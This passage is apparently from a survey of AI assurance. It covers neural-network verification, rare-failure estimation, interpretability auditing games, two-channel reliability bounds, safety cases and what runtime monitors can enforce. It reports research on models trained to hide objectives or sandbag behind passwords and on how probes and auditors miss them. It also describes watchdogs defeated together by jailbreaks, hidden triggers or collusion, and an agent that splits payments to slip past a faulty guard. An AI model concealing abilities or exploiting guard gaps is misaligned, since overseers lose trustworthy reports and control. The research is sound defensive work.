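The program can tighten the bound by branching, or splitting the problem into smaller ones. From 93 to 96 litres, a is at most 1 and b at most 4, so s is at most −2. From 96 to 100 litres, a is at most 5 and b at most 1, so s is at most −1. The output is negative in both ranges, which completes the proof.

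Straight lines can give tighter bounds than fixed ranges. Between 93 and 100 litres, a never rises above a line that climbs from 0 to 5, and b never rises above a line that falls from 4 to 0. The sum of the two lines never exceeds 5, so s is at most −2, this time without the program having to split anything. The best tools combine such lines with branching, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

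The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible pieces of advice on how to turn. Researchers wrote ten properties the advice should satisfy, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each.

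A successful proof covers every input in the stated range. A tester who tried 100 values for each of the five inputs would need ten billion runs and still couldn't be certain about the values in between. But counting the inputs that violate a property is harder than deciding whether any does, so Levy and colleagues' exact count could fail to finish within 24 hours on ACAS Xu networks, even though these proofs exist.

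### How far the proofs reach

Branching can produce too many cases to check individually. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Good bounds rule out most of these at once, but no method can do so efficiently for every network unless it can also efficiently solve 3-SAT, a famously hard problem.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all of them. Ladner and colleagues include a set of networks built from such puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 exactly when the example condition fails. Other neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can then produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could verify all networks quickly could also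 solve all 3-SAT puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Networks trained for practical use may be much easier to verify than the worst case.

The 2026 competition included these networks:

| Network | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout stated ranges of five inputs |
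| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly |

The properties that tools try to prove are much narrower for larger networks. Tools can attempt proofs about networks with millions of parameters partly because each proof covers only small changes to one picture. A pedestrian detector needs to work on all street scenes, and nobody can specify those as a range of pixel values.

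Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams, and 11 entered in 2026. The largest network in the competition is still VGG-16, a benchmark since 2022. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model that researchers often use in audits, has about 500 times as many parameters. The vision transformers in the table are closer to language models in design, but their builders had to keep them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

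Levy and Perl's limit of a few thousand neurons looks too strict for narrow questions. The leading tool settled 95% of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. But researchers had trained these classifiers to resist small changes to the image. The most accurate one labelled about 85% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% that tiny changes would not alter the label. For a similar network and larger changes, the figures were 57% and 35%.

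Certification also depends on the verification tool being correct. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

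One way to apply proofs to language is to verify a small classifier attached to a large model. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A tool can prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list within a certain range. Such a network could guard a larger system, but the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

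### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even without a proof, examining a model's internals may help estimate how often it fails, especially when failures are too rare to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two alternatives to sampling on small language models. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for how unusual those inputs are. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and the search was the better of the two.

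Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took up the same problem, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They report that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. In a safety case, that would be a dangerous mistake. Their own method works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages:

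1. Collect a population of activations typical of the model's inputs, and score each by how close it comes to producing the rare output.
2. Set a threshold that a known share of the population passes. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
3. Shift the copies at random, within limits that keep them typical and above the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the population produces the rare output, then multiply the shares together.

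If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The program only needs a series of one-in-ten events to produce this estimate, so it doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-billion event.

The limits in step 3 come from a mathematical approximation of typical activations, so any error in that approximation affects the estimate. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, the new method was usually more accurate than the best earlier one, which tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu note that an auditor who worries more about missing a failure than about raising a false alarm may prefer an overestimate.

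In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They start with inputs that follow a bell curve, then calculate each layer's average activations, how the activations vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. They tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons.

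Using as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times too small for those runs to measure, with a typical error below 30%. It continued to outperform sampling for probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

These networks had random weights, and the method has no comparable guarantee for trained ones. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will require records of training, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for access to development records. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for a board game or a simulator but not for street scenes or invoices.

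### Auditors with and without access

Interpretability researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect something in a large model's activations, such as signs of deception. They also use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into features, many of which people can label. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations and watch how the output changes.

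Auditing games measure how much such tools help. One team plants a hidden trait in a model, and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. So auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much each form of access contributes.

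*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set auditors a harder task, which was to detect models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors first had 160 working hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers.

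Studying the answers failed because the planting team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker. Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the planting team had also given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits caused false alarms.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples. A single correct example restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the training also improved some harmless models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

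Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. For many safety cases that is enough, because the developer can train the model on a few correct answers and then measure the ability, whether or not the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides for reasons of its own.

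Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each version not to admit its trait. The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

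With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

Tools that used the internals helped only with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

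In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, up from 1 with chat alone, but two of the black-box tools led to success in 15.

These results count against the idea that present interpretability tools are the best way to find unwanted traits, but they count less against access in general. The most successful black-box tools need control over the raw text that the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. All 14 traits also show up in the outputs once the auditor asks the right question. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret code, like the one in Srivastava's construction, an auditor has practically no chance of sending that code.

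The auditing agent was also a fairly small model, and it used some tools poorly. In one case, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming puzzles, which related directly to the audited model's habit of faking solutions to programming tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

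### How an explanation can mislead

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They doubt that current interpretability methods can handle the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. The case for inspection depends most on handling those failures.

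The tools rest on simplifying assumptions. The simplest probes detect a concept only if the model stores it as a single direction in the space of its activations. If the model stores it in another way, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few features from a large stock. Barez and colleagues list several problems with them, including features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

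A second difficulty is that a model may contain information without using it. A probe might show that the invoice agent's activations encode whether a supplier is new, but not that the agent uses this information when it decides to pay. To find out, a researcher has to change that part of the activations and see whether the decision changes.

A partial explanation can also persuade people more than it should. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. An auditor who discovers that a detector responds to legs and heads may stop looking before finding that it also responds to zebra crossings.

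### Is running the model enough?

Shen rejects the demand for interpretability, arguing that the ability to run a black box at will is necessary and sufficient for trust. People can trust a model only to do something in particular, so Shen starts with a trust contract that specifies the tasks, the kinds of data and what counts as success. Anyone who can run the model on any data can then measure, without looking inside, whether it fulfils the contract.

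Shen thinks looking inside is not sufficient either, except for simple models and contracts. Programmers test complicated software even after reading every line, and drugs need trials however good the theory behind them is. Doctors also rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

Running a model is sufficient in principle, but a certifier has limited time and data, and Shen acknowledges that the effort can be enormous. If data from real use aren't available before deployment, certifiers can't measure whether the model fulfils the contract and have to infer it from other evidence. Certifiers of new systems are usually in this position, and it is where an explanation helps most. Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce the data needed and can help when nobody has fully specified the contract.

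The electrocardiogram example is also weaker than it seems. The machine's designers understand how it works, even though the doctor doesn't, and their understanding is normally part of the evidence for certifying it. A learned model lacks that evidence because nobody has that understanding of it.

Shen's other claim, that testing is necessary, is more convincing. A proof about a network can establish the wrong property or rely on a faulty verification tool, and running the finished system is a good way to discover either problem.

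Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between that of Shen and that of Casper and colleagues. They want every auditor to have at least black-box access, because the results clearly concern the actual system and the same test still works after the developer changes the model. But they accept that this access isn't always enough, since auditors cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They propose treating each audit as a statistical test. The auditor decides what to presume about the system and how many errors of each kind to tolerate, then works out what further access would supply the missing evidence.

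### What a probe would have to show

Suppose a company wants to use a probe in the safety case for its invoice agent. The probe should raise an alarm whenever the agent registers an invoice as fraudulent but pays it anyway.

The company first needs to know how often the probe misses such a payment. If the probe detects all of 300 known cases, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like those. But known cases are hard to find, so researchers usually create them by training a model to misbehave. That model's activations may differ from those of a model that developed the fault on its own. The company should therefore test the probe on models trained in several different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend for all auditing tools.

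False alarms matter as well. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 invoices a year and knowingly pays ten fraudulent ones. A probe that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of payment would catch nearly all ten, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Employees could check four or five alarms each working day, so the probe might be useful for screening payments. But a single alarm would be poor evidence that the agent is dishonest, since only about one in a hundred would be correct.

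The probe also has to work when someone tries to defeat it. The double negatives in Taylor and colleagues' game show that an irrelevant habit can set off a probe that worked well in development. The safety case should include tests by a separate team that tries to cause false alarms and hide real cases from the probe.

Taylor and colleagues also required the auditors to present evidence that a referee could follow. The probes did badly on this requirement because their results were hard to interpret and the auditors couldn't tell what score a harmless model should get. A certifier using probes would need the scores of comparable harmless models and an experiment showing that the signal a probe detects affects the agent's decisions.

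All this evidence applies to one version of the model. The tank's guard stays valid when engineers replace the controller, but retraining the invoice agent changes its activations, so the company would have to revalidate the probe after every update. If the developer also used the probe's alarms to train the agent, the agent might learn to avoid the alarms while still paying the invoices. The company would then need a second probe that was not used in training.

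## The case for sharing the burden between guard and component

Tests and probes alone give too little evidence to certify a learned model, and a guard can enforce only rules that someone has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the choice between trusting the model and guarding it as a matter of degree. They ask how much "credit" a safety case takes for the learned component, or how much its argument depends on the component behaving well.

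Moon and Varshney give the model no credit, since their proof lets it return any action. At the other extreme, engineers give a component full credit based on how its developers trained, tested and examined it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the component little credit. Their methods resemble those engineers already used for bought-in software of uncertain origin, which also had to work inside critical systems even though nobody could vouch for it.

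### Layers of simpler guards

Nuclear power stations divide the work among three layers. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety target. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rarer.

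Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. One learned system drives, a second, built differently, watches for danger, and a conventional emergency brake with no learned parts backs up both. Suppose the driving system detects a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Neither the second system nor the brake can tell a box from a boulder. The brake would stop the car hard at the last moment, but the second system could already have changed lanes as a precaution.

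The brake supports the claim that the car won't hit the obstacle. The safety system only has to support the claim that the brake seldom needs to act, and modest confidence is enough for that, because its mistakes lead to a hard stop and not to a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several such arrangements:

| Arrangement | What safety depends on | Strength of the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component alone | The component | None |
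| Component, plus a guard that uses the component's own picture of its surroundings | That picture | None |
| The same, but two different perception systems build the picture | Their not making the same mistake | Weak |
| Component, plus a conventional backup guard | The backup guard | Strong, if the backup covers the hazards |
| All of these together | The backup guard | Strong, and the backup acts less often |

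The condition in the fourth row is hard to meet on a public road. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and emergency braking addresses only some of those categories. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Safety depends on the learned layers for any hazard the conventional brake misses.

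Bloomfield and Rushby suggest narrowing this gap with several conventional guards, each for particular driving conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while cameras and speed control might suit a highway. The car then needs a detector to recognise the current conditions, and this detector becomes part of the trusted base.

### A complex channel and a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calculates how much a simple backup adds to the reliability of a complex system. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they are free of faults. Its target was to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, meaning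 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let q be the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q.

The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A fault-free channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault.
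2. Assume the worst about a faulty simple channel, namely that it fails on every demand on which the complex channel fails. The probability of a system failure is then the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault.
3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about that channel. It says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

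If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10 million.

Engineers who multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels must make a much stronger assumption, that the channels fail independently. Channels often don't, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying these rates gives 1 joint failure in a million demands. But both channels fail on 1% of the hard demands, or 1 demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

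Littlewood and Rushby avoid this error because their second step assumes that the failures overlap as much as possible. They need independence only between a failure of the complex channel on a given demand and the existence of a fault somewhere in the simple channel.

They extend the result to a monitor that checks a continuously working component, so it also applies to guards. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a forbidden payment on 1 invoice in 1,000, and the company puts the chance that its guard has a fault at 1 in 10,000. The probability that a given invoice leads to a forbidden payment is then at most 1 in 10 million. If the company gives the agent no credit and assumes it always proposes forbidden payments, the bound rises to 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance that the guard has a fault.

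Sharing the burden lets engineers use each kind of evidence where it works best. Testing alone can't support a claim of 1 failure in 10 million, but the clean record on 3,000 test invoices does support 1 in 1,000. The rest of the evidence comes from verifying a small program. Littlewood and Rushby regard values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, although they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

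Giving the component credit lowers the estimated risk less over a long period than for a single invoice. In a year with 100,000 invoices, the agent would propose about 100 forbidden payments. A fault-free guard would block them all, but a faulty one might let them all through. The chance that at least one goes through during the year is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000, the same as with no credit for the agent. A good agent reduces the worst case from 100,000 forbidden payments to about 100, but the company has to improve the guard to make the worst case less likely.

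### Doubts that the channels share

Assessors never know p and q exactly, and their estimates may be linked. For example, if the complex channel fails a test, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements and that the simple channel's designers did too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that the product formula deals with dependence between the channels' failures but not with this dependence between the assessors' beliefs.

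Littlewood and Rushby handle it by adding a term C, the probability of some common cause that defeats both channels:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p × q.

In the invoice system, the supplier register would be a common cause of failure if both the agent and the guard rely on it. If a fraudster adds an account to the register, the agent may pay it and the guard will approve the payment.

Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends that assessors claim a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failure. Using that value for C raises the bound from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the new bound comes from C, so making the agent or the guard ten times better would hardly change it. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor can justify a smaller allowance if it checks the system's safety requirements directly and shares little with the component except, perhaps,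 sensors.

The formula also leaves out the harm a guard can do by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were fighting a series of stalls, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor worked as designed, treating such readings as physically implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. It triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays just when they needed them. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a simple monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system, because its rule was a poor indicator of the fault it was meant to detect and a false alarm could do so much harm.

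### Why two learned channels may fail together

When nobody can write a simple guard, engineers may use a second learned model to check the first. If each model fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 100 million. But engineers can't plausibly claim that either model is free of faults, so they can't use the product formula and have to justify the assumption that the models fail independently.

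Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to do that for such small probabilities. Supporting the figure of 1 in 100 million at 95% confidence would take about 300 million representative tests without a joint failure. Fewer tests can support a more modest claim, or reveal that the models fail together too often.

There is also good reason to expect joint failures, because some situations are hard for any model, however its developers trained it. In San Francisco, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, and the taxi dragged the victim along the street. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. Two perception systems from different suppliers could both have gone wrong there.

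Fixing the failures that engineers observe may not help much, because a system may have a great many faults that each rarely cause a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a system that has 100 serious faults, each triggered once in 100 million demands, with one that has 100,000 faults, each triggered once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers would have seen practically all the faults of the first system but only about 1% of the faults of the second.

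The overlap is likely to be greatest when the guard is part of the model it guards. Developers often train a language model to avoid harmful outputs, but if the model misreads an invoice, its internal guardrails work from the same misreading. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guardrails can help but see no way to assure the benefit. They want developers to provide interfaces through which customers can attach their own guards.

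Clymer and colleagues consider an agent whose outputs pass through several "watchdog" models. They list reasons why all the watchdogs might fail at once: similar training data, a jailbreak that works on every model, a hidden trigger that someone planted in each, a trick that gets the agent past every watchdog, or models that wait for a chance to misbehave together. They are more optimistic than Bloomfield and Rushby about the problem of similar training data. They suggest training the watchdogs on different data and say that developers can easily check by experiment whether this makes the models' mistakes less correlated. That seems right for mistakes common enough to measure, but it gives little reassurance about models that behave well until the experiment is over.

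### Components that find the guard's errors

The third step of the two-channel proof assumes that a fault in the guard doesn't make the component more likely to fail. This is reasonable when faults are accidents, but not when something steers the component towards the guard's faults.

Suppose a company wants its guard to block any invoice above 5,000 euros, but a programming mistake makes the guard check each payment separately. An agent that is rewarded in training for each invoice it settles may learn to split a 6,000-euro invoice into two payments of 3,000, which the guard lets through. The agent needs no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets invoices settled. A fraudster who sends in many differently worded invoices could find the same gap.

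The agent's failure rate then depends on whether the guard has a fault. An agent that proposed forbidden payments on 1 invoice in 1,000 when tested without this guard might propose them on nearly every large invoice once it has learned to exploit the fault. As p in the formula rises towards 1, the bound rises towards the probability that the guard is faulty, and the agent's good test record no longer lowers it.

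If q is the probability that the guard has any fault at all, the no-credit bound of 1 in 10,000 still holds, because a fault-free guard blocks every forbidden payment, however carefully an adversary chooses it. The bound does not hold if q means that the guard misses 1 forbidden output in 10,000, because that guard certainly has faults and someone will eventually find them. If a learned filter misses a random 1 in 1,000 harmful outputs, an attacker who can try 5,000 different ones has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts. Test results on random outputs are therefore weak evidence of how well a guard withstands a component or user that looks for its errors.

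### Four kinds of safety-case argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds, according to why a catastrophe won't happen:

- **Inability:** the AI system couldn't cause one even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it couldn't cause one given the restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
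- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers judges it safe.

A guard on outputs supports a control argument. Tests of what a model can do support an inability argument, while tests of how it behaves and evidence from its internals support a trustworthiness argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, inability and trustworthiness arguments both take credit for the component, but a control argument doesn't have to.

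A control argument requires the developer to keep the model's weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the guard. If the guard contains a model, the control argument also depends on other kinds of argument. For example, Clymer and colleagues require a trustworthiness argument for a watchdog model that checks an agent's outputs. Moon and Varshney observe that research on AI control shows monitoring can lower the rate of harm without eliminating it.

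Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness and deference as AI systems become more capable. As models become able to do more harm, developers can no longer argue that they are harmless, and restrictions may stop working once people can't easily check what the models produce. Checking is easier for a narrow interface such as bank transfers, because a program can check an amount and an account number however capable the model is.

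Since 2024, others have turned these categories into more detailed arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a template from the UK's AI Security Institute for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and a sketch of a control argument. Both build on the 2024 framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

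Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, find much of this work too narrow. Developers tend to build a model first and then argue from tests that they can release it. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. That would supply some of the evidence that a black-box test leaves out. But a record of careful decisions doesn't show how the finished model works, so it would justify only limited credit for the component.

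They also worry that separate safety cases for different stages of development would hide how those stages affect each other. Companies that buy a model usually get no safety case for it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They used a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model, on which it could build its own control argument, but that developers don't currently make these available. Without one, the company has to gather its own evidence about the model or set p to 1 and rely entirely on its guards.

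## Which requirements can be enforced by watching outputs

A company that relies entirely on its guards needs to know which requirements a guard can enforce. Security researchers have studied this since about 2000, mostly for ordinary untrusted programs. Most of their theorems also apply to learned models, because they assume nothing about how a program determines its actions.

A guard that blocks everything prevents every forbidden payment, so a useful definition of enforcement has to rule it out. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) say a guard enforces a requirement only if it is both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets through meets the requirement, and transparent if it leaves alone any program that already meets the requirement.

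### Runs and the requirements on them

A run is the sequence of actions a system takes, such as reading invoice 117, asking for approval and then paying it. It may be finite or go on forever.

Shields enforce only safety properties, such as "never pay more than 5,000 euros at once". Every run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation.

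A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Formally, every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "Eventually pay every approved invoice" is a liveness property, because an agent that has ignored an invoice for a year could still pay it tomorrow. Many requirements have both a liveness part and a safety part, such as "eventually pay every approved invoice, and never pay any other".

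A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs taken together. Suppose the invoice agent also agrees payment dates with suppliers, and the company wants to hide its cash balance from them. The dates the agent offers must not depend on that balance. If the agent offers to pay in 60 days, nobody can tell from this run alone whether the balance affected the offer. They would need to know what the agent would have offered for the same invoice with a different balance.

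### What a guard can enforce by blocking

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt it enforces nothing but safety properties. The proof rests on the monitor's limits:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that depends on other runs.
2. It cannot see the future. If the run so far breaks the requirement, the monitor has to halt the program now, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might stop before taking that action.
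3. It has to halt a bad run after finitely many steps, so every bad run must contain a point at which the violation is already definite.

Any requirement that a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property by definition. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more intelligent monitor has the same limits. Letting the monitor replace a bad action with an acceptable one, as a shield does, also makes little difference.

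The theorem doesn't imply that a guard can enforce every safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, found that the class of requirements in the earlier work included some that no monitor can enforce. According to Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor that halts programs can enforce a requirement exactly when the requirement is a safety property, an algorithm can tell whether any finite run complies, and a program that does nothing complies. The last condition is needed because halting a program doesn't help if doing nothing already breaks the requirement.

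Monitors that halt programs are easy to combine. Two running side by side enforce both requirements, since either can halt the program. Guards on machines that can't simply stop are harder to combine, as with the robot that needed a shield for each obstacle.

### Deadlines and other events that a guard cannot prevent

Schneider pointed out that "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property once someone sets a maximum waiting time. The violation is then definite as soon as the time runs out. But a guard may still be unable to enforce the deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed this by separating the events a guard can prevent from those it can only observe.

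One example bars logins for three units of time after a failure. A guard can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the logins. Another example requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. If no delivery has been made just before the deadline, the rule hasn't been broken yet, so a transparent guard has to let the run continue. The next clock tick breaks the rule, and halting the program then doesn't make the delivery happen.

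Basin and colleagues prove that a guard of this kind can enforce a requirement exactly when three conditions hold. The requirement must allow doing nothing at the start, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a run so far could still meet the requirement, and every violation must be made certain by an action the guard could have blocked. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" fails the last condition because the guard can't block the passing of a deadline. A guard that could make the payments itself could still get invoices paid on time, just as a backup controller can apply a rover's brakes.

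The hot-water tank's shield avoids the same difficulty by enforcing a stricter requirement than "never overflow". It never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. According to Schneider, a monitor that enforces a stricter requirement also enforces the original one, but it may halt runs that would have been harmless.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. An editing monitor can hold an action back while the program carries on as if the action had happened. If later actions make the whole sequence acceptable, the monitor releases what it held back. Database software handles transactions similarly, making changes permanent only when the whole transaction is complete.

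Suppose the invoice agent must eventually enter every payment in the ledger. When the agent proposes a payment, a monitor that can only block must either allow it, though the agent may never record it, or block it, which may stop an agent that was about to record it. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent submits the ledger entry, then release both. If the agent never submits the entry, the monitor never releases the payment, so no payment goes unrecorded.

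Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce renewal properties, provided that doing nothing complies and an algorithm can decide whether a finite run complies. Under a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when the run so far complies at infinitely many points. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

The ledger rule has this property only if the agent finishes recording one payment before it makes the next. Suppose the agent makes payment 2 before recording payment 1, makes payment 3 before recording payment 2, and continues like this forever. It eventually records every payment, but at least one is always unrecorded. A monitor that has to preserve the order of actions could therefore never release them.

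Holding an action back also fails if the program needs the action's real result. If a monitor reports an email as sent while holding it back, no reply will come. If the ledger entry must include the bank's reference number, the agent can't write the entry until the payment has gone through. Delay is also a problem for actions that depend on time. A payment in a foreign currency, for example, may cost more by the time the monitor releases it.

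### Gates in front of tool calls

Most guards for AI agents decide on each tool call before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what such a guard can enforce. The guard sees every call that has taken effect and the one the agent now proposes, which it can allow, block or replace with another.

Ray proves that the gate can enforce a requirement exactly when it is a safety property, at least one possible run satisfies it, and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable. Letting the gate substitute calls doesn't enlarge this class, although it may make the agent more useful. The requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is outside the class. An editing monitor could enforce it by holding the payment, but a gate has to decide on the payment before it is clear whether the confirmation will come.

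MENTOR, the shield for agents that follow procedure manuals, enforces only a weaker version of such duties, because it can stop an agent from exiting early but can't make it do the work.

Ray gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. It may not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day, and it may send nothing after the user withdraws permission. A gate can check both rules from the record of calls. The assistant must also never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. To enforce that rule, the gate must determine whether a text contains personal data. The theorem assumes correct answers to such questions.

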